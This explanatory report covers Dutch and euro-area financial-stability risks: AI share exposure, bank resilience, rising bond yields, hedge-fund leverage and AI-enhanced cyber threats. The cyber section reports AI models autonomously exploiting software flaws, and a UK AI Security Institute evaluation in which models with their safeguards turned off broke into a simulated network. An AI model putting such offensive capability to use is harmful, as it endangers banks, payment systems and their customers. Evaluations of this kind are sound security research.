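The €13.5 billion clearly excludes most technology shares. DutchNews.nl's *Central bank warns pension funds about US tech investments* (2025), which covered a DNB analysis, reported that Dutch pension funds, insurers and investment funds held more than €200 billion of them, twice as much as in 2020. Rising prices may account for part of the increase. Caribbean Focus, covering the same analysis, reported that nearly €95 billion was in the seven largest American technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Pension funds alone held more than €150 billion in technology shares at the end of July 2025.

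If the shares of those seven companies fell by 30%, the Dutch institutions would lose about €28.5 billion, more than twice the €13.5 billion. The €28.5 billion figure somewhat overstates their exposure to AI, because Apple earns most of its money from phones and Tesla from cars. Prices and holdings have also changed since 2025.

These larger figures help explain DNB's concern about pension funds. In November 2026, it warned that a sharp correction caused by disappointing AI profits could hit them hard, according to Drimble's *AI-teleurstelling op beurzen kan pensioenfondsen raken, zegt DNB* (2026). Business AM's *De Nederlandsche Bank waarschuwt voor groeiende risico's van AI en cyberaanvallen* (2026) also listed pension funds among those a crash could hurt.

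In September, Allianz Trade, which sells insurance against unpaid debts, similarly argued that Dutch pension funds and other large investors could suffer if AI earned less than expected. Its parent group's researchers found that the hidden debts of the five hyperscalers had grown from $573 billion to almost $2.6 trillion in a year, according to Analist.nl's *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*. Allianz Trade benefits when companies worry about unpaid debts, but the researchers' estimate is lower than those the Fed and the ECB later published for larger groups of companies.

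The available figures count different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added together:

| Holder | What the figure covers | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch investors, not specified further | AI investment | About €13.5 billion | November 2026 |
| Dutch pension funds, insurers and investment funds | Shares in technology companies | More than €200 billion | 2025 |
| The same Dutch institutions | Shares in the seven largest American technology companies | Nearly €95 billion | 2025 |
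| Dutch pension funds | Shares in technology companies | More than €150 billion | July 2025 |
| Largest Dutch insurers | Private credit of all kinds | More than €16 billion | 2025 |
| Dutch households | Investments of all kinds | €241.9 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| All holders, in any country | Hyperscalers' bonds in euros | About €40 billion | August 2026 |

An investor with a large holding may be able to withstand a fall in prices if it doesn't have to sell soon. A pension fund with 10% of its assets in technology shares would lose 3% of its assets if those shares fell by 30%. Its members might receive lower pensions, but the fund wouldn't have to sell anything unless it needed cash.

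Euro-area investors have similar portfolios. In November 2025, the ECB expected non-banks in the euro area to lose money if AI earnings disappointed, because their American holdings were large and concentrated. In May 2026, their share portfolios were still concentrated in a few large American companies, especially AI-related ones. Euro-area households own many of these shares indirectly, through funds, insurers and pensions.

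The dollar's exchange rate also affects these investors. If American shares fall by 20% and the dollar falls by 10% against the euro, a European investor loses 28% in euros. Frightened investors often buy dollars, which would reduce that loss, but they might not if the trouble began in the United States.

### Why a small exposure can be misleading

An institution can lose more from other investors' sales than from its own AI holdings. Suppose an insurer has €1 billion in AI shares and €50 billion in ordinary corporate bonds. If the shares fall by 30%, it loses €300 million. If investment funds that need cash then sell corporate bonds, pushing bond prices down by 2%, the insurer loses another €1 billion. A report on its AI exposure would include only the shares.

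Leverage can hide a further risk, but DNB's warning about leverage and complex structures is hard to judge without knowing how it measured the €13.5 billion exposure. If the figure covered only investors' own money, and they held assets worth three times as much, as in the fund example, those assets would total about €40 billion. A 10% fall would then cost them about €4 billion, or 30% of their original stake. If the figure already included assets bought with borrowed money, a 10% fall would cost €1.35 billion.

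Investors are also exposed indirectly when AI companies invest in one another. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and to provide another $105 billion towards a data centre for it, according to Landymore. The value of a Dutch saver's Nvidia shares therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI can attract enough paying customers.

A small direct exposure may lead to only small losses if the owners have little debt, can wait for prices to recover and hold different assets from the investors who are selling. DNB has started to collect some of the missing information by asking the largest pension funds and insurers about their private investments.

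### How well banks could absorb losses

Banks have a lot of capital and few direct investments in AI, which is the best evidence against a banking crisis. They can also use profits to cover losses before they have to draw on their capital. Euro-area banks earned a return of close to 10% on their shareholders' money in 2025, although results varied between countries.

In May 2026, DNB examined a scenario in which the war in the Middle East deepened and energy prices stayed high. In that scenario, the Dutch economy shrank by 1% in 2027, and the average core capital ratio of the largest banks fell by about two percentage points to 15.7%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch financial watchdogs warn of “toxic” risks from war and AI* (2026). The core capital ratio is a bank's most reliable capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. At 15.7%, the banks would still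 be well above the regulatory minimum.

Smaller Dutch banks also did well in a separate test, keeping enough capital as a group in a severe economic shock, according to DNB's *Stresstest bevestigt veerkracht kleine en middelgrote banken* (2026). This doesn't rule out problems at a single bank, but the failure of one small bank is unlikely to stop payments or lending across the country.

DNB's May scenario was about war and energy prices, so it doesn't show directly what an AI correction would do. Expensive energy mainly hurts households and factories, which borrow heavily from banks. Losses on AI shares would fall more on shareholders and funds, and reach banks later. Dutch banks should therefore find an AI correction easier to survive than a recession of similar size, unless many funds withdrew their deposits at once.

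Investors seem to share this view of the banks. Bank shares fell in early 2026, partly because of worries about loans to private markets, but the extra yield investors demanded on bank bonds stayed low. The ECB concluded that investors expected lower profits but didn't doubt that the banks could repay their debts. Technology shares fell sharply in July and early November, but later in November the ECB still considered euro-area banks well able to absorb shocks.

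The IMF's global test, which combined an AI correction with other shocks, produced a worse result, with banks holding 22% of global banking assets falling short of their capital requirements. But the test covered banks in many countries, and some of those banks are much weaker than Dutch ones. European banks could still lose money if a foreign bank they had lent to failed.

### Estimates of the economic damage

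Furman estimated how much American growth would slow if the AI boom reversed, and his estimate is the most useful starting point for judging how much a correction would reduce output. It implies that after two years the economy would be about 0.75% smaller than it would otherwise have been, a loss of roughly $250 billion a year.

The estimate leaves out most of the damage that a financial crisis would do. Bank losses matter because a bank's capital supports a much larger amount of lending. If a bank with €8 of capital and €100 of loans loses €1 and can't raise new capital, it has to cut its lending by €12.50, to €87.50, to keep the same ratio of capital to loans.

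A bank with plenty of spare capital can take the same loss and keep lending. Dutch banks could probably do this, since their core capital stays well above the minimum even in DNB's war scenario, but the banks that fell short in the IMF's test could not. Furman's figure is therefore a reasonable guide if well-capitalised institutions bear the losses, but too low if the losses force many banks to cut lending.

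The IMF and DNB scenarios don't include the missing number. The IMF's 22% measures a shortage of bank capital and combines several shocks, so it doesn't show how much damage an AI correction alone would do. DNB's 1% is a fall in Dutch output caused by war and expensive energy, and it is a different kind of figure from Furman's. If the Dutch economy would otherwise have grown by 1%, a 1% contraction would leave it about 2% smaller than expected.

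### When successful AI causes losses

Lenders can also lose money if AI works well enough to harm the businesses they lend to. In early 2026, investors began to worry that AI would make some businesses and jobs obsolete. According to the ECB's May review, shares in software companies weakened, some large technology companies' shares fell sharply, and the effects spread to private markets. The private credit funds that hit their withdrawal limits had lent heavily to both software and AI companies.

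Software companies used to look like safe borrowers because their customers kept renewing their subscriptions. Suppose one earns €20 million a year before interest and owes €120 million at 9%, so it pays €10.8 million a year in interest. A rival then uses AI to offer a similar product at a much lower price, or customers use AI to write their own. If the company's earnings halve to €10 million, they no longer cover the interest. A buyer willing to pay six times yearly earnings would offer €60 million, so the lenders would recover only half of their money.

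If a software company fails, its lenders may find little to sell except programs that customers no longer want, while lenders to a data centre could at least try to sell the building and the chips.

An investor with shares in both the software company and its AI rival might still make money, because the rival's shares could rise by more than the software company's fall. The software company's lenders get none of the rival's gains, so loan losses can increase while the share market is rising. A supervisor who watched only for a fall in AI shares might notice those losses late.

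Banks could suffer in the same way even if they have never lent to an AI company. A bank may have lent to a customer service company and given its employees mortgages. If AI replaces much of their work, the company may default, and some of the employees may struggle to repay their mortgages. The bank would probably not have counted any of these loans as AI exposure.

The effect on banks and workers depends heavily on how fast the change happens. If AI replaces a company's business over ten years, the company can repay most of its five-year loans first, and banks can stop making new ones. If the replacement takes two years, many of the loans will still be outstanding. Workers would also have less time to find other jobs.

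A lender could partly protect itself by financing both data centres, which might fail if AI disappointed, and software companies, which might lose their customers and fail if AI earned large profits. In either case, the other group might still repay its loans.

This protection would fail if AI became both very capable and very cheap. Customers could replace their software with AI, and competition might leave AI companies with too little income to pay for the data centres. The ECB has named cheaper AI models as one threat to AI companies' earnings, according to The Brussels Times. Lower prices would raise profits at businesses that use AI, which would offset some of the damage to the economy but do little for a lender whose borrowers were mostly software companies and data centres.

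## High public debt and rising interest rates

Government debt could contribute to a correction in AI shares and make it more harmful. If investors demand higher yields on government bonds, they will pay less for AI shares. If those shares fall, a heavily indebted government has less room to support the economy. The IMF stressed the danger of a jump in yields, DNB stressed the lack of fiscal space, and the Parliament's analysts stressed the cost of refinancing old debt.

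### Government bond yields in late 2026

The US ten-year government bond yielded 5.01% on 4 December, 0.90 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). The German ten-year yield was 3.25% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *德国10年期国债收益率下跌5个基点至3.25%* (2026). It had risen from 2.85% in late June to 3.48% on 21 September before easing.

Other large borrowers also pay more to borrow. In August, investors sold government bonds around the world, and long-term yields reached multi-year highs in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026). The US 30-year yield passed 5.3%, its highest since 2007. The IMF's Dabla-Norris and Valdes report in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (2026) that the average ten-year yield of the Group of Seven, which includes all four countries,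 rose by more than one percentage point between February and September.

### Why yields have risen

The yield on a long-term bond is the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the bond's life plus a *term premium*, the extra return they want for committing money for so long. If they expect short-term rates to average 3.5% for ten years and want a premium of one percentage point, the ten-year yield is 4.5%.

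Both parts have risen since the war in the Middle East began, according to Yicai's account of the IMF's October report. The war raised energy prices, which raised inflation. Central banks responded by raising interest rates, and the ECB notes that investors expect further increases. The term premium has risen mainly because investors worry about lasting budget deficits, high debt and the many new bonds that governments will have to sell.

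Vizer divides the US yield differently, into expected inflation and the *real yield*, the return above inflation. Investors expect inflation of 2.11% a year over the next decade, less than they did a year ago. The real yield, now 2.90%, therefore accounts for the whole rise. Inflation can still be a cause, because investors may expect central banks to bring it down with high interest rates. But the figures suggest that investors do not fear lasting inflation in the United States. Heavy government borrowing can also raise the real yield, as can strong investment and the faster growth that investors expect from AI. Dabla-Norris and Valdes include the last two among the causes.

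Interest rates began rising well before the war. The economist Robin Brooks (2026) writes in *Anatomy of the Global Bond Market Sell-Off* that investors have been selling government bonds on and off since 2022 in almost every advanced economy except low-debt countries such as Switzerland and Sweden. This supports the view that high public debt helps push up interest rates, although the low-debt countries differ from the others in other ways too.

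Brooks (2026), in *Market Complacency on US Fiscal Risk*, also compared US yields with those of other advanced economies, adjusting for the cost of protection against exchange-rate changes. The comparison showed no sign that investors were penalising the United States in particular, though they may still be worried about public debt in many countries at once.

Brooks expects a "slow burn" rather than a sudden collapse, because governments will try to hold yields down. In August, the US Treasury said it would buy back more of its own bonds, and long-term yields fell.

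### How higher yields reach a government's budget

When yields rise, a government pays the higher rate only on new bonds, so its interest bill rises gradually. Suppose its debt equals 100% of GDP, it refinances one eighth of that debt each year, and yields rise by 1.5 percentage points. After one year it pays the higher rate on debt worth 12.5% of GDP, which adds about 0.19% of GDP to its annual interest bill. The extra annual cost reaches 0.75% of GDP after four years and 1.5% after eight, when the government has refinanced all the debt.

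If the government refinanced a quarter of its debt each year, it would pay an extra 0.38% of GDP after one year and the full 1.5% after four. Dabla-Norris and Valdes say several advanced economies are borrowing for shorter periods, which means they have to refinance more of their debt each year. Buybacks can have the same effect if a government pays for its long-term bonds by selling short-term ones.

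The example assumes that all the old debt carried a yield 1.5 points below the new one. Some governments face a bigger jump. Germany sold ten-year bonds at yields below zero in 2020 and will have to replace them in 2030. At the current yield, the new bonds would cost it over three percentage points more.

Higher interest costs also reduce the deficit a government can run without increasing its debt relative to GDP. The largest such deficit, before interest payments, is

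p = d × (g − i) / (1 + g)

Here p is the deficit before interest and d is the debt, both as shares of GDP, g is the yearly growth of the economy including inflation, and i is the average interest rate on the debt. With debt of 100% of GDP, growth of 5% and interest of 3%, the government can run a deficit before interest of up to 1.9% of GDP without raising its debt ratio. If the average interest rate rises to 4.5%, that limit falls to 0.5%. A government running the 1.9% deficit would then have to cut spending or raise taxes by a total of 1.4% of GDP to keep its debt ratio steady.

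Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the global government deficit before interest payments at about 3.3% of GDP in 2026 and estimate that it would have to fall to about 2.6% to stabilise the debt ratio. They expect the average interest cost of government debt to rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031. In the United States, interest payments were about 2.8% of GDP before the pandemic and are on course to reach 5.7% by 2031, about as much as the country will spend on Social Security, its public pension programme.

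The slow rise in interest bills gives governments time to adjust. Bondholders, by contrast, lose money as soon as yields rise.

### Higher yields and AI share prices

Higher yields hurt AI shares in particular because their expected profits are far in the future. A rise in expected inflation does less harm than a rise in the real yield, because companies can usually raise their prices, and so their profits, along with inflation. The past year's increase in the US yield was the more harmful kind, a rise in the real yield.

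Higher yields are a likely reason the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio fell during 2026. Prices still rose because analysts raised their earnings estimates. If they stopped, another rise in yields would be more likely to push prices down.

Some of the rise in yields could be good news for AI companies. If investors demand higher yields on bonds because they expect AI to speed up growth, they should also expect higher profits. A rise caused by doubts about public finances would bring no such benefit.

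Higher yields also make new AI debt more expensive. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds at 6% pays $100 million a year more than it would at 5%. A hyperscaler could easily afford that, but a smaller company that rents out chips at a thin profit might have to cancel a data centre.

### Less room to respond than in 2020

Governments borrowed heavily during the pandemic in 2020 to support workers and businesses. The US ten-year yield was below 1% for most of that year. A government that borrows an extra 10% of GDP pays 0.1% of GDP a year in interest at a rate of 1%, and 0.5% at a rate of 5%.

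Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that high debt, renewed inflation and expensive borrowing leave policymakers much less room to respond than in past shocks. Dabla-Norris and Valdes cite evidence that long-term US interest rates have become more sensitive to projected government debt in recent years, so announcing a large support programme might raise the cost of all new borrowing.

An AI correction might need much less government support than the pandemic did. Even a heavily indebted government could probably offset much of the 0.75% loss of output that Furman's estimate implies. A financial crisis would cost far more, because governments might have to rescue banks while tax revenue was falling.

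Central banks could also help by cutting interest rates. The ECB has more room to do so now than at the start of the pandemic, when its main rate was already below zero. A slump in AI investment would probably reduce inflation, which would allow central banks to lower rates. But they might have to keep rates high during the slump if energy prices jumped at the same time, which is the kind of coincidence that worries DNB.

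### When bonds and shares fall together

Many investors hold government bonds partly to cushion losses on shares. Suppose a saver has €60,000 in shares and €40,000 in bonds, and the shares fall by 20%. She loses €8,800 overall if the bonds gain 8%, but €15,200 if they fall by 8%.

Whether bond prices rise or fall when shares fall depends largely on why shares are falling. Disappointing AI profits would weaken the economy and lead investors to expect lower interest rates, so bond prices would rise. Inflation or worries about public debt would push down both bonds and shares, as the energy shock did in the spring of 2026.

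Bonds cushioned the fall in technology shares this autumn. Between early October and 24 November, the Nasdaq-100 dropped by about 13%, which meets the usual definition of a correction, and the S&P 500 dropped by about 7%. Over the same period the US ten-year yield fell from 5.22% to 4.92%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026) and *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (2026). That fall in yield raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 2.3%. A portfolio with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in such bonds would have lost about 3.4%, compared with 4.3% if bond prices had not moved.

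Yields rose again at the start of December. Analysts at Dekabank, a German bank, attributed the rise partly to the recovery in share prices and more expensive oil, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Anleihen geben etwas nach* (2026). Investors who worry about AI profits therefore still seem to treat government bonds as a refuge. The autumn's trading offers little evidence of what they would do if public debt itself were the problem.

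A fall in bond prices would also hurt borrowers who use bonds as collateral. If a pension fund has pledged €1 billion of bonds and their price drops by 8%, it may have to supply another €80 million. It might then sell shares to raise the money.

### Hedge funds in government bond markets

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people and often borrow heavily, have become large holders of government bonds. Their share of outstanding US Treasury securities rose from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025 (Randall, 2026, *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*). The funds' total assets, including those bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026 (Peck, 2026, *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*).

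Much of the growth in their Treasury holdings came from the *basis trade*, which the IMF's *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026) describes. In this trade, a fund buys a Treasury bond and sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. The fund profits if the futures price is slightly too high compared with the bond's price.

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money and $98 million borrowed through a *repo*, a short-term loan with the bonds as collateral. If the fund earns $100,000 over three months after all costs, it has made only 0.1% of the value of the bonds, but 5% on its own money.

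The fund has little exposure to the direction of yields, because if they rise, it loses on the bonds but gains about as much on the futures. The danger is that its lenders become nervous and will lend only $96 million against $100 million of bonds. The fund's $2 million would then support a holding of just $50 million, and it would have to sell half its bonds. If many funds do this at once, they can set off a spiral of forced sales. Hedge funds unwound many such trades in March 2020, and the market calmed only after the US Federal Reserve bought Treasuries on a huge scale.

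Hedge funds also link government bonds to AI shares because they buy both with borrowed money. A fund that loses money on AI shares may sell Treasuries to meet a margin call. If enough funds did so, bond prices could fall along with share prices, even if investors were no more worried about inflation or public debt.

The IMF also found that many hedge funds hold the same positions. In periods of stress, the shares that hedge funds own most widely lose four percentage points more from peak to trough than those they own least widely. Some of the losses reach *prime brokers*, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. When hedge fund returns fall by about two percentage points, prime brokers' returns fall by 1.4 points in the same month.

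Governments need hedge funds as buyers of their bonds, and yields might already be higher without them. In normal times, these funds also make bond markets work better. Hedgeweek reported that central banks are reducing their bond holdings, which leaves governments more dependent on investors who react quickly to prices.

According to Yicai, the funds have also begun to reduce the risk by repaying part of their repo borrowing against US and euro-area government bonds, without visible strain in the repo market. Trading conditions were good in the United States and had improved in the euro area and the United Kingdom, but were still getting worse in Japan. This is only partly reassuring, because the funds could sell gradually while their lenders were calm. The IMF believes enough leverage remains for a disorderly sell-off.

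### Whether AI borrowing raises governments' costs

AI companies and governments both sell long-term bonds, often to the same investors. An insurer that spends €100 million on Alphabet's bonds has €100 million less for German government bonds, unless it has new money or sells something else. The IMF argues that this competition adds to the pressure on government yields but does not appear to consider it the main cause, according to Randall.

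The ECB has looked for such an effect in the euro area and found nothing significant so far. In the letter of 6 November, Lagarde wrote that euro-area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds smoothly and had also recently increased their holdings of government bonds. If AI companies were crowding out governments, investors would more likely have bought fewer government bonds or demanded higher yields on them.

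This result is unsurprising because the hyperscalers have about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, while euro-area governments owe more than €13 trillion, over 300 times as much. The German yield rose over the summer, when hyperscalers were selling bonds in euros, but energy prices and expected rate rises are much more plausible explanations than those sales.

The letter does not settle the question for the United States, where AI companies borrow far more. The US government borrows roughly $2 trillion a year to cover its deficit, so the $680 billion of AI-related debt companies had issued by October is large enough to have some effect on US yields. Companies can also push yields up by building with their own cash, because that leaves them less to save or lend.

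Dabla-Norris and Valdes point out that higher American yields can raise borrowing costs elsewhere. European governments could therefore pay slightly more to borrow because of AI even if no hyperscaler sold bonds in euros, and a study of euro bond sales would be unlikely to detect this. The effect would reverse after an AI correction, because companies would borrow and build less. Governments might then be able to borrow at slightly lower rates just as their tax income fell.

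## Cyberattacks as a risk to the financial system

A cyberattack can stop a bank's payments within minutes, whereas high public debt and rising yields weaken the financial system over months or years. Olli Rehn, governor of Finland's central bank, notes in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* that work on financial stability has traditionally focused on matters such as debt and banks' capital. Capital absorbs financial losses but doesn't keep a bank's computers running, so a bank that easily passes a stress test may still be vulnerable to an attack.

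### How an attack on one firm could spread

Banks pay one another all day, and each relies on incoming payments to fund some of its outgoing ones. Suppose a large bank normally receives €6 billion a day and sends out the same amount. If an attack leaves it able to receive money but not to send it, by evening it holds €6 billion that other banks were counting on. They have not lost the money, but some are short of cash and may delay their own payments, which leaves still more banks short. The central bank can usually stop the shortage from spreading by lending to these banks against collateral. In *Cyber risks also relevant to financial stability* (2022), DNB studied when an incident at one institution could threaten the whole system, and one of its scenarios involved an attack on interbank payments.

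An attacker who changes a bank's records can do more harm than one who shuts down its machines. If someone altered 5,000 of a bank's five million account balances, the bank would have to check all five million because it wouldn't know which were wrong. It could restore last night's copy of its records, but it would then have to reconstruct today's payments. If the changes began a month ago, the recent copies would contain them too. Meanwhile, other banks might refuse its payment orders because they couldn't tell real ones from forged ones.

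A cyberattack can also harm banks that were not attacked if it frightens their customers. DNB warns in its cyber strategy that a large incident could damage trust in the whole sector. If customers of a healthy bank then withdrew more than it holds in cash and reserves, it would have to borrow or sell assets.

The attacked bank may be safe from such a run while its systems are down, because its customers cannot move their money. The run could start when it reopens, or at a similar bank that is still working. Deposit insurance is less reassuring than usual here because it covers customers when a bank fails, up to €100,000 each in the EU, but does not give them money for daily expenses while their bank is offline.

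Several firms can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. If ten banks use ten different IT suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, at least one bank goes down about one year in ten while the others keep working. All ten almost never fail together. If they all use one supplier with the same 1% chance, all ten go down together about once a century. The average number of bank failures is the same in both cases. A large supplier may well have better security than ten small ones, so sharing one can make outages rarer but still make a crisis more likely.

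The AFM, the Dutch markets authority, said in May that dependence on a few service providers was making the financial system more vulnerable. Flaws in software that many banks share could also set off a chain reaction, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

### How often this has happened

No cyberattack is known to have caused a system-wide financial crisis. In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF put financial firms' direct losses from cyber incidents at about $12 billion over two decades and judged that none of the incidents had been systemic. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, earned more than four times that amount in 2024.

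Some incidents have disrupted parts of the financial system without causing a systemic crisis. In November 2023, criminals attacked the American securities unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of US Treasury trades, but the wider Treasury market kept working. In July 2024, an attack on C-Edge, an Indian technology supplier, cut about 300 small banks off from payment networks for roughly a day. These banks handled only a small part of India's payments. The same month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide, including some at banks.

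Twenty years without a financial crisis caused by a cyberattack make a very high annual risk implausible, but a moderate risk is still possible. Even if the chance of such a crisis had been 14% a year, the world would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one for 20 years. The record also comes almost entirely from a time when attackers had to do most of the work themselves, without AI.

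The attackers' motives may have helped too. A thief who wants a ransom needs a working payment system to collect and spend it, though a hostile government may want the system to stop.

### What changed in 2026

During 2026, AI models became much better at finding unknown flaws in software and exploiting them with little human help. In the spring, Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) still described a "qualitative leap" in attack tools from AI and quantum computing as a possibility. By July, Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough that some versions were available only to selected users. Georgieva had warned in June that AI of this class "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026).

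In a formal warning published on 7 July, the ESRB called the new models a source of systemic risk and said it was essential to protect the most important payment and settlement systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported further progress. Two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The two models had their safeguards turned off and some extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network.

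Lower costs may matter as much as greater skill. Suppose a skilled team charges €50,000 to attack one company and succeeds 2% of the time. If an AI system can do the same work for €500, the same money pays for a hundred attempts, and about two should succeed. Small firms that were never worth a skilled team's time become worth attacking, including suppliers with access to large banks' systems.

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, examines how AI and cybersecurity affect each other. According to EconoTimes, the review says that more capable and autonomous AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and that cheap autonomous tools may make them easier to launch. Defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and respect limits on their use, and regulation slows their decisions. A bank may need weeks to approve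 an AI tool that will handle customer data, while a criminal can start using it the same day.

In Frankfurt on 20 November, Lagarde described AI combined with cyber threats as the worry "that keeps me awake". She said attackers were anonymous and hard to trace, and that "toxic states" seeking to disrupt the world might be financing some of them. This helps explain why she ranked the threat first among her immediate concerns. If some attackers want disruption for its own sake, past attacks for profit are a poor guide to future ones. She gave no estimate of how likely a serious attack was.

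In a speech in Venice in June, she had compared the international response she wanted with nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The comparison has limits, because a government can count missiles and inspect uranium plants much more easily than it can track copies of a computer program.

AI may also weaken *encryption*, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and help banks check that payment orders are genuine. In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned organisations to improve their protection quickly because of advances in AI, according to EenVandaag's *Digitale beveiliging veroudert snel, hoe zorgelijk is deze ontwikkeling?* (2026). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the warning. The same week, Anthropic said it had found a way to break a strong form of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many of today's methods.

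If criminals could forge payment orders, banks could no longer trust their data, just as after an attack on their records. This is not the case today. Matthijs van Amelsfoort, director of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning did not concern an acute weakness, that warnings about quantum computers dated back to 2014 and that preparations were under way. Marco Doeland, head of security at the Dutch Banking Association, said banks needed to know which methods they used and be able to replace them quickly. Anthropic's result makes speed more important, because a bank may have to replace even its newest protection.

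### Defence, urgent repairs and the November outages

Banks can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. They have some advantages over attackers, since they can inspect their own programs in full and search them continuously. Suppose a bank's software has 1,000 flaws, and the bank finds 950 of them with an AI model and repairs them. An attacker with the same model will probably find few of the remaining 50, because the model has already missed them once. An attacker with a better model may find many more, and one serious flaw can be enough for an attack to succeed.

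Access to the best models is therefore very important. TechCentral.ie reported that euro-area banks could not use the restricted versions of models such as Mythos when the ECB wrote to banks in July. The restrictions kept the models away from criminals but also stopped these banks from using them for defence. Such restrictions do more good than harm only while attackers have nothing similar. Developers can also give trusted defenders early access, so that they can fix weaknesses before equally capable models become widely available.

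The ECB told banks in its July letter that recent developments had "potentially profound implications" for the security of their systems, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. It asked them for plans by 31 October. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reported that the plans should prioritise faster repairs, AI-based monitoring and closer checks on suppliers. The ECB also postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risks from September to February to give banks more time to address the new threat. The delay was sensible, since the staff who fill in the questionnaire may also be the ones needed to strengthen the systems.

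Sijmen Ruwhof, a Dutch security specialist, told EenVandaag that attackers were moving further ahead of defenders. Doeland replied, in effect, that banks watch their systems continuously and that customers can trust their security. Both could be right, because defences can be good enough today even if attackers' lead is growing.

A bank normally tests a software repair, known as a *patch*, before installing it, because a faulty one can stop its systems. Suppose the bank needs 15 days to test and install a patch, and attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so the bank finishes in time. If AI lets attackers do it in two days, the bank is exposed for 13 days unless it cuts back on testing.

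In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026), the ESRB said that if experts discover too many critical flaws at once, financial firms may have to choose between leaving themselves open to attack and installing patches with less testing, which could cause outages. For example, a bank that installs 200 patches a year, of which one in 200 causes an outage, can expect one outage a year. If it has to install 1,000 and lighter testing doubles the failure rate, it can expect ten.

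Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the US aviation authority grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching, part of a wider effort by organisations to fix flaws that AI had found.

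The NSA case supports the ESRB's concern that hurried repairs can cause outages, but it is only one case and did not involve a financial firm. The other outages may have come close together by chance. A bank's customers cannot at first tell a failed patch from an attack, and the bank itself may need hours or days to find out. Rumours of an attack could therefore start withdrawals even when no attack has occurred.

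### DNB's advice to households

In May, DNB ranked cyber and operational risks among the biggest threats to financial stability. It urged financial firms to repair weaknesses quickly, recover in good time and have a fallback. In November, DNB's Sleijpen said that society should prepare for a financial-sector outage lasting several days because AI had increased cyber threats, according to Nieuws.nl's *Banken raden voorzorgsmaatregelen aan na cyberwaarschuwing DNB* (2026).

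DNB also said that a bank would eventually be hacked, according to NPO Radio 1's *Zijn Nederlandse banken goed genoeg beveiligd tegen cyberaanvallen?* (2026). This is closer to a forecast than DNB's other warnings, but it gives no date, and a hack need not cause a long outage. For example, an intruder might steal some customer data without disrupting payments.

DutchReview's *Hackers could take Dutch banks offline for days, warns DNB* (2026) summarised the advice as being ready for three days without a bank card. The three-day period comes from the National Forum on the Payment System, a Dutch body chaired by DNB that brings together banks, shops and consumers. In 2025 the forum suggested keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, or €200 for a couple with two children.

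Households need to take out the cash before an outage. Cash machines could easily supply €1.6 billion if eight million households each withdrew €200 over several months, but many machines would run out if all those households tried on the same afternoon. During an outage, some machines might not work at all. A second account at another bank would also help if only one bank were down, but not if a supplier that both banks use had failed.

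The Dutch Banking Association repeated the advice to keep cash but said that Dutch payments were very reliable and that banks often practised for outages. In April, DNB (2026), the AFM and the finance ministry also held an exercise called Sierra, in which specialists in card payments, cash, capital markets and cybersecurity rehearsed a joint response to a disruption of the whole sector. Gore-Langton reported that DNB wants financial firms to hold regular drills with energy and telecoms companies as well. A bank's back-up computers are of little use if the bank has no electricity or its customers have no internet connection.

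Three days without card payments would probably not cause a financial crisis by themselves. Most people would make their purchases later. The Dutch economy produces about €3.3 billion a day, so if the outage permanently cost a tenth of three days' output, the loss would be about €1 billion, or less than 0.1% of yearly GDP. The damage would be much greater if banks could not restore their records, or if customers no longer trusted them when they reopened.

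### Whether an attack and an AI correction would coincide

The authorities often mention cyberattacks and an AI correction together, but they do not necessarily expect both at once. dpa-AFX's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026) reported that the ECB warned of cyber risks in addition to the possible bursting of an AI bubble, which treats them as separate dangers. According to DutchNews.nl, Sleijpen spoke in May of a "potentially toxic cocktail" in which one shock could amplify another, which can happen without the first making the second more likely.

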